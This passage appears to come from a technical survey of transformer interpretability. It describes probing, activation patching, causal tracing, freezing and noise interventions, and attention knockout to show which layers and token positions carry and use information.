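A language model predicts the next token from the top state at each position. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether states also contain information about the tokens after that. For example, GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York", and the question is whether "York" can be predicted from a state at "in", before the model has produced "New".

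"Future Lens" tested whether a single hidden state in GPT-J can be used to predict tokens beyond the next one. The researchers first trained linear models to make these predictions, but their best method used GPT-J itself to read the state. They copied the state from the original run, which they left unchanged, into a second run on ten artificial input vectors trained to bring out information about later tokens. The copied state replaced the tenth vector's state at the same layer. They then gave the second run the token "New" and checked whether it predicted "York".

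Accuracy for the second token ahead peaked at more than 48%, at layer 14 of 28. Guessing from the preceding token alone, such as guessing "York" from "New", was right 20.1% of the time. For the immediate next token, accuracy was highest at the last layer. When GPT-J gave its next token a probability above 90%, the method got the second token right 95% of the time, compared with 26% when that probability was below 30%. The tests included only cases where the model had predicted the next token correctly, so accuracy on ordinary text may be lower.

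The method partly explains the peak at layer 14. In the second run, the prediction of "York" comes from the later column for "New", so a state copied in at layer 28 cannot help, whatever it contains. The decline towards the top therefore doesn't show that the states lose the information. The rise in the lower half is better evidence, because the copied state becomes more useful there even though fewer layers remain to read it.

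### Distances between states

Other measures use only the positions of states relative to each other, without labels or the unembedding matrix. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) followed texts from 30 MTEB tasks through the layers of 31 models, with one vector per text at each layer. One of their measures compares each text's nearest neighbours at adjacent layers, dividing the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in at least one. If each list has ten texts and eight are in both, the score is 8/12, or 0.67. In six base language models, which had no special training for text embedding, the average score was 0.12 higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third, so texts changed neighbours less between adjacent layers late in the model than early on.

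They also tracked the main directions along which the texts differ and how sharply these turn from one layer to the next. In the base language models, the sharpest turn came after the middle layers, at a relative depth of 0.78 on average. In embedding models built on encoders like BERT, it came at 0.56.

A layer that changes the geometry only slightly can still matter for performance. When Jiang and colleagues removed the layers that changed neighbourhoods least, average performance fell further than when they removed layers at random. They tested five models, only one of which was a base language model.

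None of these distances involve the model's predictions. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through each of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and took the state of the fourth token from the end. For every pair of passages, they measured the angle between the two states and how much the model's next-token predictions at those positions differed. They then calculated the correlation between these two measures at each layer.

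In the early layers, the angle between two states was not correlated with how similar their predictions were. A clear correlation appeared only in roughly the last third of the layers, where states at a smaller angle to each other tended to go with more similar predictions. The pattern disappeared when the words were shuffled. Straight-line distance didn't show it, because that distance also depends on the lengths of the states. This fits the unembedding step, in which lengthening a state multiplies all the token scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

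When Haim and McNamee instead used the state at the final full stop of every passage, so that the token was always the same, the correlation rose gradually with depth. Part of the sharp change therefore depends on comparing different tokens. In lower layers, two states may differ mostly because one belongs to "river" and the other to "king", and that difference is little help in predicting what comes next.

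### States of generated tokens

Most of these studies use the states of text given to the model. The states of tokens the model generates behave differently. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave 1,024 image captions to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. They averaged the final-layer states of the 128 tokens it generated for each caption, then checked whether captions with similar averages belonged to images with similar representations in a separate vision model.

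The average over generated tokens scored 0.410 and the average over prompt tokens scored 0.184, where 1 means the two sets of similarities match perfectly. The generated-token average also scored higher than any single generated token, so no single state held all the information. Averaging the prompt tokens gave no such improvement, probably because the early ones had no access to the rest of the caption.

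The "middle" in the title refers to mixtures of token positions, not to layers. For prompt tokens, intermediate layers gave the best match, in line with Skean and colleagues. For generated tokens, late layers did well and intermediate layers lost their advantage. Wang, Isola and Cheung leave the reason open. Their result limits any general claim that middle layers contain the best representations, since the best layer also depends on whether the tokens were in the prompt or generated by the model.

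### Readable but unused

A property can be readable from a state that does not influence the answer. For example, a probe might read the country perfectly from the top state of "Italy", even though that state cannot affect the next token.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision transformer that counts objects in images, treating each patch of an image as a token. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the states at patches showing objects, but replacing those states did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the states at the same patches changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. These middle-layer states may have contained information needed for the count, such as the presence of one object, which later layers still had to combine.

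A probe can do some of that combining itself. Suppose a state contains the numbers 17 and 25 along two separate directions, and the model never adds them. A linear probe trained on sums can learn to add the two values and output 42, so its accuracy would wrongly suggest that the model had computed the sum. More powerful methods of reading a state can do more computation of their own, which makes the *Future Lens* result harder to interpret. At layer 14, the method that used GPT-J's own upper layers was right about twice as often as the linear models, but those layers may have worked out some of the information after receiving the copied state.

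Even when a model uses a property, a probe may rely on a different representation of it than the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements. It split the model's states into many small features and removed some of them to see whether the model's behaviour changed. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction were often not the ones that affected behaviour. Selecting features by both alignment and how active they were changed the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

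The information that can be read from a state is sometimes also what the model uses. Belrose and colleagues found that removing the directions the tuned lens relied on most also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. In Chameleon-7B, a probe restricted to a single direction worked well from layer 0 to layer 15 and perfectly at layer 5, where changing the state along that direction also had its largest effect. But the probe alone could not have singled out layer 5 from the others in that range.

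In the two-factor account, a state's influence depends on how much information it has gathered and how much later layers still use it. A probe can estimate the first factor, but measuring the second requires changing the state and checking whether the output changes.

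## Experiments that swap or restore single states

Researchers test whether a hidden state matters for the output by replacing it during a run and checking whether the answer changes. This method is called activation patching. Repeating it at every layer and token position measures the effect of each state.

### How activation patching works

Take the prompts "Marie Curie was born in" and "Pierre Curie was born in", which the 32-layer example model completes with Warsaw and Paris. To test the state of "Curie" after layer 12, a researcher would:

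1. Run the model on the Marie prompt and save every state.
2. Run it on the Pierre prompt and note the probability of "Warsaw".
3. Run the Pierre prompt again, but overwrite h(2, 12) with the saved state from the Marie prompt, and let the model compute the higher layers as usual.
4. Check how far the probability of "Warsaw" has risen.

The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Mapping all of this short prompt takes 165 such runs, one for each state.

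To compare prompts with each other, researchers often put the result on a common scale:

score = (patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched)

Here "source" is the value in the run that supplied the state. If the probability of "Warsaw" is 0.02 in the Pierre run, 0.82 in the Marie run and 0.42 after the replacement, the score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5. A score of 1 means this one state was enough to produce the source's output. A negative score means the replacement moved the model further from that output.

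### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that needs only one prompt. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to find the states that matter when GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completes a fact. For a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model in three ways:

- **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its states.
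- **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
- **Restored run.** They add the same noise but reset one state, h(i, l), to its clean value. The model computes everything after that without further interference.

If P is the probability of the correct answer in each run, the two quantities of interest are

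total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of h(i, l) = P(restored at i, l) − P(corrupted)

The total effect measures how much damage the noise does, and the indirect effect measures how much of that damage restoring a single state repairs. Meng and colleagues ran each prompt with ten samples of noise, whose standard deviation was three times that of the model's embeddings. Noise of one standard deviation did too little damage for the restored runs to be informative.

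They averaged over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Two regions of the grid had strong effects. One was the final position in the upper layers, as the wiring guarantees. The other was the last token of the subject in the lower middle layers:

| What they restored | Where | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
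|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten successive MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten successive attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten successive attention outputs | Final position, around layer 32 | about 8 |

Restoring a single state a third of the way up the model therefore recovered nearly half of the lost probability. The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for the same state, which would make the recovery about a third. The MLP and attention figures are not directly comparable with the figure for one hidden state, because Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP or attention outputs at a time after finding that restoring one had almost no effect.

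GPT-J, with 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX, with 44, showed a similar pattern, although the peak came at different layers. In GPT-NeoX, restoring states at tokens before the last subject token made the right answer less likely. One clean state among noisy ones is an unusual combination for a model, and restoring it does not necessarily help.

### Why noise on a long name produces a middle peak

The peak at the last subject token is partly due to where the noise is added. Suppose "Space" and "Needle" are one token each. Restoring the embedding of "Needle" leaves "Space" noisy, and in the next few layers attention copies information from "Space" to "Needle", so the state at "Needle" is damaged again.

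A clean state from a higher layer at "Needle" already combines both words, so restoring it repairs more of the output. Near the top layer, the final position has copied the information it uses from "Needle", so restoring the "Needle" state has little effect. The effect is therefore largest in the middle layers.

For a one-token subject such as "Italy", restoring its embedding removes all the noise, so the indirect effect equals the total effect at the bottom of the column. The number of tokens in a name can therefore determine whether a map has a middle peak in that column.

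The model probably does more at the last subject token than gather the words of the name. Meng and colleagues restored a state at that token but held the token's MLP outputs at their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. A clean state in a low layer apparently helps because the MLPs above it turn it into something the final position can use.

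This test is biased, since later layers add more corrupted MLP outputs to a lower state than to a higher one. But holding attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such difference between low and high layers, which makes the bias a less likely explanation for the MLP result. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and based a method for editing the model's weights on this idea.

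### From the changed word to the final position

Newer experiments mostly swap states between two real prompts, which avoids the unnatural inputs that noise creates. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, gave three language models pairs of prompts like these:

- "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the"
- "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the"

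The prompts differ only in their second token, which determines whether the model should continue with "linguist" or "actor". The model makes this prediction at the fourteenth and final token. Swapping the hidden state at the second token changed the prediction in the lower layers, and swapping the one at the final token changed it in the upper layers.

Zhang and McCoy also tested which part of a state is responsible for the effect of such a swap. They trained a simple formula to approximate each state from three pairs of a word and its role, such as "actor" and subject. They then built the state for one prompt from the state for the other, changing only the part that represented the subject. Patching with these constructed states gave almost the same map as ordinary patching, with a correlation of 0.9998 in OLMo-2-13B. This correlation somewhat overstates the match, because many cells are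 close to zero in both maps. Still, the result indicates that the swap works by changing who the subject is and leaves the rest of the state mostly unchanged.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) maps the same movement in stories about families. One short example is "Adrian is a brother of Jim. Juan is Adrian's brother. Therefore, Juan is Jim's", where the answer is "brother". Changing the second "brother" to "uncle" changes the answer to "uncle". The researchers took states from the model's run on the original story, inserted them one at a time into its run on the changed story, and measured how much each one restored the original answer.

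Their recovery score has the form given above. For each run, they subtracted the score that the unembedding matrix gives the new answer from the score it gives the original one. If this difference is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. They set negative recovery values to zero, so their maps cannot show which replacements lowered the difference below its value in the changed run.

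Two curves summarize each map. Recovery at the changed word falls from 1 with depth, while recovery at the final position rises from 0 to 1. In the models that Curth and colleagues had not trained on the task, longer stories made recovery at the changed word fall at lower layers. Recovery at the final position also rose at lower layers on average, but this did not hold in a version with more varied family relations.

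The sample was small, with at most 30 stories for each model and length. It included only stories where changing the word changed the model's answer, regardless of whether the answers were correct. The curves therefore show when the models moved the information, but not whether they reasoned about it correctly.

### What a swapped state contains

A map of effect sizes shows that a state affects the output, but not what the state contains. Swaps at layers 25 and 32 could each change the answer for a different reason. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed prompts so that each kind of content a state might hold would lead to a different answer.

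The experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that takes images as well as text. Each image was a strip of panels, and each panel held a shape with a letter inside. The question had the form "What is the letter inside the star?" Each test copied a state from a source run, which had its own image and question, into a target run.

Suppose the source question asks about a heart, which is in panel 3 of the source image. The target question asks about a star, which is in panel 1 of the target image. The model's answer after the swap then reveals what the copied state contained:

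| Letter the model gives | What the copied state contained |
|---|---|
| The letter in the target's star | Nothing that affects the answer |
| The letter in the source's heart | The finished answer |
| The letter in panel 3 of the target image | A pointer to a place, "panel 3" |
| The letter in the target's heart | The request, "find the heart" |
| The letter in the target panel where the source image has its star | The layout of the source image |

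The final position in this task is a colon, just before the answer letter. Up to layer 20, swapping its state left the target's answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. From layer 23 to layer 29, the swap made the model give the letter in panel 3 of the target image. The state at those layers contained a location, and the model still had to read the letter there. From layer 30 on, the swap transferred the answer itself in at least 95% of cases.

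At the word "star" in the question, the bottom state is only the word's embedding, so it can contribute only the request. Around layers 16 to 20, the state at "star" also contains the pointer to the answer's location, though swapping the whole state there has a weak effect. The pointer then moves to the colon.

Gandikota and colleagues traced each step to particular attention heads. Sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21 find the panel. Replacing the outputs of those heads at the word "star" transferred the pointer in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. The request reaches these heads through their queries, and the image through their keys. Replacing only the queries of the eight heads most important for that input transferred the request in 81.0% of cases, and replacing only the keys of eight heads transferred the layout in 83.1%. Replacing both transferred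 the complete pointer in 95.0%.

Another group of sixteen heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, copies the pointer to the colon. To test this link on its own, the researchers gave only those heads the altered state at "star" and left the rest of the target run unchanged. The model still followed the source's pointer in 89.0% of cases.

The content of a column also changes across layers when several panels match and the model has to list their letters. Gandikota and colleagues took the state at the comma that follows the first letter and copied it into the colon of a run that had not yet listed anything. Copying at layer 20 made the model skip a panel as if it had already named it. Copying at layers 22 to 28 made it pick the panel that the source run would have named next, and copying from layer 30 onward made it give the source run's next letter. Swaps in this column therefore have a strong effect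 over much of the upper half of the model, but what they transfer depends on the layer.

### States from failed chains of thought

Patching can also test whether a state contains information that the model failed to use. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems. They first asked the model to reason step by step (chain of thought) and saved the states of all the tokens it wrote. Then they asked for the answer alone, replaced the state at the final position of that prompt with one saved state from the same layer, and let the model continue writing.

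Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with step-by-step reasoning and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one saved state produced the correct answer when patched into the model's run on the short prompt. This was true for all but six of the about 200 problems that the model had got wrong with step-by-step reasoning.

The 99.5% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers tested every written token at every second layer, so a chain of 150 tokens gave about 2,400 attempts. With that many attempts, even a small chance of success on each would produce at least one success for almost every problem. The share of patches that succeeded says more:

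| Layers | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| Best single layer | 32.7% (layer 17) | 35.3% (layer 28) |

Patching worked best at a middle layer in Llama and at the last layer, layer 28, in Qwen. The last layer's state at the final position directly determines only the next token, so the patch in Qwen must work by changing the first token of the reply, from which the model then continues.

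Whether the model wrote out its reasoning after a patch helps to explain which patches succeeded. In Llama, the answer was right 62.5% of the time when the patch led the model to write out full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when the model gave only a final answer, which is not much better than without a patch. Patches using states from verbs succeeded more often (41.8%) than those using states from numbers in a calculation (13.2%), and states from early in the chain worked more often than later ones.

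Many of the patches may only have switched the model from answering immediately to reasoning step by step, and the new reasoning then solved the problem. This explanation fits the results and is simpler than a hidden solution. When the model had room to write, patching at the best single combination of layer and relative token position, early in the chain, led it to solve up to 80% of the problems, close to the 84.6% it solves when told to reason.

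As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of the patches still worked. This shows that the content of the state usually matters, but not whether that content is information about the problem or a general instruction to reason, because a random vector contains neither. States from the reasoning about a different problem would be a better control. There is better evidence that failed chains contain less useful information than successful ones. A randomly chosen successful chain had a higher share of working patches than a randomly chosen failed chain in 82% of comparisons.

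### Averages and individual prompts

The best-known maps are averages over many prompts, and the map for a single prompt can look quite different. Meng and colleagues show that the decisive word is "Windows" in the map for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in the map for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", which is the first word of the name in both cases. They also report that picking the best state at the last subject token separately for each prompt raises the average repair from 8.7 points to about 11. Picking the highest of many values inevitably raises the average somewhat, but part of the increase probably reflects peaks at different layers for different prompts.

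In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated causal tracing on grammatical agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". They no longer found a clear division between MLPs at the subject and attention at the final position, and it was also missing from many maps of factual prompts. They report that averaging did not change this finding. The two regions in the averaged map of GPT-2 XL are therefore a poor guide to how the model completes sentences in general.

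Prompts about facts can also differ in how the model gets the answer. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 correctly completed facts in Meng and colleagues' dataset. They judged that GPT-2 XL probably used such a shortcut for 510 of them. For 365, the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the fact.

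They then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models:

- **Exact recall:** a correct answer about a well-known subject, stable across different wordings, with no sign of a shortcut.
- **Shortcuts:** a stable answer about an invented person, about whom the model cannot have learned anything.
- **Guesswork:** an answer of the right type, such as a city, that changes with the wording.
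- **Ordinary text:** a continuation that does not state a fact.

Causal tracing results differed for each set. Only exact recall had a clear peak for MLP outputs at the last subject token in the middle layers. For guesswork and ordinary text, the strongest effects were in the late layers at the final token position, while for shortcuts no position stood out.

When Saynova and colleagues combined 330 prompts that the model answered by exact recall, 340 by shortcuts and 330 by guesswork, the average effect again peaked in the middle layers. A strong effect in one third of the prompts can produce such a peak. If the effect there is 0.40 for that third and 0.05 for the rest, the average is about 0.17, more than three times the value for the rest. Someone reading the averaged map would assume that every prompt shows the pattern, when 67% of them don't.

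Saynova and colleagues note that the filters they used to sort prompts miss some shortcuts, and that the maps also change with how probable the model's answer was. Exact recall tends to come with higher confidence, so confidence could account for some of the difference. The study still strengthens the original finding in one respect, because the middle peak is clearest for the prompts where the model most plausibly recalls a fact.

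### The choice of damaged words

Adding noise to the subject can reveal only how the model uses information about the subject. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead added noise to the words that express the relation, such as "was born in", then restored MLP and attention outputs across layers and token positions. Nearly all the effect came from the last relation token. Averaged over the layers, the effect there was 2.23% in GPT-2 XL and 3.15% in GPT-J, compared with at most 0.06% at any other position. In Llama 2, the effect at the last relation token was only 0.06%, but still higher than at the other positions.

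Liu and colleagues conclude that the model processes the relation at its last token, from the early layers to the upper middle ones. But in their prompts, the last relation token is also the final position, where every transformer must assemble its prediction. An experiment would need prompts with words after the relation to separate processing the relation from assembling the prediction.

The low values at the subject are also hard to interpret. If the damaged words all come after the subject, the causal mask keeps the noise from reaching the subject's states, so they are the same in the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring them cannot change anything, however much the model depends on them. Some of the prompts also had relation words before the subject, and there the noise could reach it. A low value in a patching map therefore means only that the state does not transmit the particular difference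 between the two runs, not that the model could do without the state.

### Effects that no single state shows

Suppose "was" and "born" both hold a copy of Marie Curie's first name, and the final position can use either copy. Both states look decisive when tested by restoring one of them in a damaged run, because the correct answer returns, but irrelevant when tested by damaging one of them in a clean run, because the answer stays the same. If the model instead needs a different piece of information from each position, damaging either state is enough to make the answer wrong, but restoring only one doesn't correct it. Causal tracing only restores states, so it can miss information that the model has divided among several of them.

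In models trained on the family-story task, patching "brother" to "uncle" worked much better than patching "uncle" back to "brother". Curth and colleagues found that these models attend more to words like "uncle", which usually change the answer, than to sibling words, which often leave it the same. By the time of the patch, later positions had already copied "uncle", so restoring one state could not undo those copies.

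The same study shows how much a map of single states can leave out. Replacing the complete row of states after any layer would reproduce the source's answer. But in a version of GPT-2 Large with all its weights retrained on the task, replacing only the state at the changed word or only the one at the final position recovered little of the answer across a wide range of layers. The information had to be elsewhere in the row, and some of it was at the other relation words, which the retrained model used as intermediate stops. Testing only the two usual positions would wrongly suggest that these layers hold little of importance.

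A similar problem arises across layers. In GPT-2 XL, testing each MLP separately would have suggested that none of them mattered, but ten together had a large effect.

One safeguard is to test the same model in several ways. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The study combined probes, estimates based on derivatives, and activation patching of attention and MLP outputs. The methods agreed on layers 17 to 35 (counting from 0), and all except the probes singled out attention in layer 24.

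Tests can easily agree on a range that covers the upper half of the model, so agreement on one attention layer is more informative. The researchers also patched the model during a related task, sorting time spans into short and long. Attention in layer 24 mattered again, but so did a group of MLPs in layers 8 to 11, far below the range identified by the tests of preference. Those MLPs had also computed outputs in the earlier tests, but with those prompts the outputs had no visible effect on the choice.

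## Experiments that corrupt, freeze or cut off earlier tokens

Swapping one state at a time can miss information that is shared across several token positions. A broader test changes the states at all earlier positions together at a given layer, leaving only the final position intact. If the model still answers correctly, it no longer needed the earlier positions' states above that layer, however the information was divided among them. More precise tests cut the connection between two positions without editing the states at either one.

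### Noise and freezing

Besides exchanging "Italy" for "France", Ben-Artzy and Schwartz disabled the earlier tokens in three ways. Each intervention starts at a chosen layer k:

- Noise: random vectors replace the states of all earlier positions after layer k, and the higher layers then compute as usual. In one version, the researchers shuffled the numbers within each state. In the other, they drew new random numbers. Both versions keep the length of the original vector.
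- Freezing: every earlier position keeps its state from layer k at all higher layers, so h(i, l) = h(i, k) for every l above k. Layer 30 then reads the same earlier states as layer k + 1.
- Skipped attention: the layers above k leave out attention and apply only their MLPs.

In the noise and freezing tests, the final position keeps its own state, including everything it copied from earlier positions up to layer k.

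In one task, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, answered 194 questions about capitals. A worked example came before each question so that the model would answer with just the name. Freezing did little harm if it started at about layer 15 or higher, while noise did little harm only if it started at about layer 20 to 25 or higher, depending on the model. When the intervention started lower, accuracy was close to chance. In almost all cases accuracy improved abruptly at a certain starting layer, which ranged from 8 (freezing in Llama2-7B) to 25 (shuffled states in Yi-6B).

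The gap between the two thresholds shows what the earlier columns are doing at each depth:

| Intervention starts at layer (of 32) | Freezing | Noise | What this implies about the earlier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 15 | Harmful | Harmful | They still lack something the final position will need |
| About 15 to between 20 and 25 | Harmless | Harmful | They need no further updating, but the final position still reads them |
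| Higher | Harmless | Harmless | The final position has what it needs for the answer |

These experiments measure the two factors introduced earlier almost directly. Freezing tests whether the earlier positions have finished gathering information, and noise tests whether the final position has finished reading it. For capitals, gathering finishes near half depth, and reading finishes about a quarter of the model's depth later. Between these points, the earlier positions' states are complete and still in use, so they matter more to the output than the states in lower or higher layers.

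Neither threshold is exact. Under freezing, layer 30 computes its keys and values from layer-15 states, which its matrices never had to process in training. The models tolerated this mismatch, so the last useful computation at the earlier positions may come even before the freezing threshold. Noise removes information, but it also creates random keys that can attract attention, and the random values then enter the final position's state. It also overwrites the very large state of the first token, on which many heads put most of their attention weight. The noise threshold may therefore lie above the last layer that reads useful information from earlier positions.

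Exchanging "Italy" for "France" avoids this problem, because the model itself computed the new state at the same layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz paired countries at random, requiring only that both names have the same number of tokens. The exchange stopped working about two thirds of the way up the layers, close to the noise threshold. The exchange alone can't rule out that the final position was still getting information about Italy from another column, such as the question mark. The noise experiment does rule this out for the layers where the models still answered correctly, because noise covers every earlier column.

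### Tasks that need earlier tokens for longer

Capitals were an easy case. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested arithmetic, questions about a paragraph (from the SQuAD dataset) and summaries of news articles. For arithmetic they used Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, because the other three models did badly at it.

| Task and model | Freezing harmless from layer | Noise harmless from layer |
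|---|---|---|
| Capitals, three models | about 15 | about 20 to 25 |
| Arithmetic, Llemma-7B | 16 | about 29 |
| Paragraph questions, Llama2-7B | about 20 | 25 to 27 |
| Paragraph questions, Yi-6B | 25 | never fully |
| Paragraph questions, Mistral-7B | 30 | never fully |

The arithmetic problems were sums and differences of two or three single-digit numbers, such as "1+2+3=". Llemma didn't need to update the digits' hidden states after half depth, about the same point as for capitals, but it kept reading them almost to the top layer. Accuracy also rose gradually as the noise started at higher layers, without the abrupt improvement seen for capitals. Difficulty doesn't explain the late reading, because the curves for two-number and three-number problems had much the same shape, even though Llemma solved about 80% of the former and only about half of the latter.

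Mistral's results on paragraph questions are the clearest exception. Even freezing, the milder intervention, lowered its accuracy unless it started in the last two or three layers. On summaries, Mistral scored slightly below normal with frozen states, and noise clearly lowered the scores of both Mistral and Llama2. Only Yi tolerated every intervention in its top layers. The summary test used 100 articles, so small differences there mean little. Mistral's results still rule out a general claim that 32-layer models stop using earlier tokens two thirds of the way up.

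Paragraph questions and summaries also have longer answers, and each new answer token can attend to the prompt's lower layers again. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) gives a short proof that changing the prompt's states after layer l leaves the keys and values in layers 1 to l unchanged. The thresholds in the table therefore describe how high in the model each token attends to the prompt, and the model may attend to the prompt's lower layers hundreds of times during a summary.

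Skipping attention had about the same effect as shuffling the states on the capitals, paragraph-question and summary tasks. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that a model could save memory this way, since upper layers without attention need no cache. On arithmetic, however, skipping attention reduced Llemma's accuracy to chance, whichever layer the skipping started from. They suspect that the model needs attention all the way up because every digit is critical. That can't be the full explanation, because noise in the top 10% of layers was harmless. Skipping attention also removes what a position copies from itself, and it gives the MLPs inputs unlike any they received in training.

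A narrower version of the test skips a single layer, and only at earlier token positions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that skipping a late layer this way in protein language models has little effect on later tokens.

### Which layers are worth sending to another model

In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) came to the same question through a practical problem. They wanted a model that has read a text to pass on what it read, without writing it out, to another model that has to answer a question about the text. To do this, they needed to know which states are worth sending.

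The first experiments tested single positions in Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions. After a given layer, they set the hidden state to zero either at one position or at all the others. The final position mattered most, especially in later layers. This is guaranteed after the top layer, because the model predicts the next token from the final position's state alone, so only the results for lower layers are informative.

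Sending only the final state loses too much of the text, so the next experiment sent all of the states. The sender processed the text up to one layer, and the receiver processed the question up to another. The sender's states were then placed in front of the receiver's, and the receiver ran its remaining layers. This worked when both layers were early, but performance dropped sharply when the states were inserted at a later layer of the receiver. The question's tokens then have only a few layers left in which to take in information from the text, and the receiver may already be past the layers where most of that happens.

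Their final method sends keys and values from selected layers, and the receiver adds them to its own at the same layers. When sender and receiver are copies of one model, this is in effect an experiment in cutting off earlier tokens. Because the text comes before the question, the receiver gets essentially the keys and values it would have computed itself. If the sender passes on 10 of 32 layers, the question's tokens can't attend to the text in the other 22.

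With two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the answers had the following F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1.

| What the receiver gets | Countries | HotpotQA | MuSiQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Keys and values from 10 of 32 layers | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| From 16 layers | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| From 23 layers | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
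| The full text | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

In the Countries task, the text is a sentence such as "Uma is at the Mahaffie House", and the receiver has to name the country. Half of the layers are enough for that. The other two tasks require combining facts from longer texts, and each additional group of layers helps with them.

The choice of layers matters most when only a few are used. Shi and colleagues ranked layers by how much attention the question's tokens pay to the text, measured on a calibration set of as few as one example. With the best-ranked 30% of layers, a pair of three-billion-parameter Llama models scored 0.46 on HotpotQA. With a random 30%, the pair scored 0.18, lower than the 0.23 for the question alone. At 70% of layers, the gap almost closed (0.65 against 0.62). The ranking formula can also favour layers near half depth, but the settings for Llama models gave that preference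 no weight.

In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B, sending a single unbroken block of layers worked best when the block came from the middle of the model. This fits the noise experiments, in which the final position had taken the necessary information from earlier tokens by two thirds of the way up the layers. The test also adds a lower limit, since a block of early layers is a poor substitute for a block of middle ones, even though every higher layer in the sending model has access to the text's early states.

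Connecting two models at only some layers can work worse than not connecting them at all. With 9 of 28 layers connected, a pair of Qwen2.5-7B models scored 0.06 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.19 for the question alone. With 70% of the layers, the same pair scored 0.72, slightly more than with the full text. Cutting attention in many layers at once can evidently disturb a model in ways that have little to do with missing information, so the results of every experiment of this kind should be interpreted with caution.

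### Erased image tokens

Models that accept images usually turn a picture into tokens and place them before the text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) set the states of all image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT 7B to zero after a given layer and asked the model to describe the picture. Erasing the states in early layers ruined the description, but the damage fell steeply in later layers and was negligible after layer 12 of 32.

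This threshold is far lower than the one for capitals, but part of the difference may come from the measure. A second language model scored how coherent each description was, and the human raters who checked those scores judged grammar, so a fluent description of the wrong scene would score well. The result shows that LLaVA-NeXT can write a coherent description without image tokens in its upper layers, but it is weaker evidence that the details are right.

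When a question is about one detail, a model can keep using the image into much later layers. In the panel task of Gandikota and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B still had to get the letter from the image after layer 29 of 36. The comparison is loose because the two models differ, but a single threshold for image tokens seems unlikely.

### Attention knockout

None of these experiments shows which earlier tokens the final position reads at which layer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called attention knockout. It sets the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer. Softmax turns this score into a weight of zero and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. If a head had given three positions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first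 would leave 0.6 and 0.4. The method leaves the hidden states at both chosen positions unedited, and other positions can still read them.

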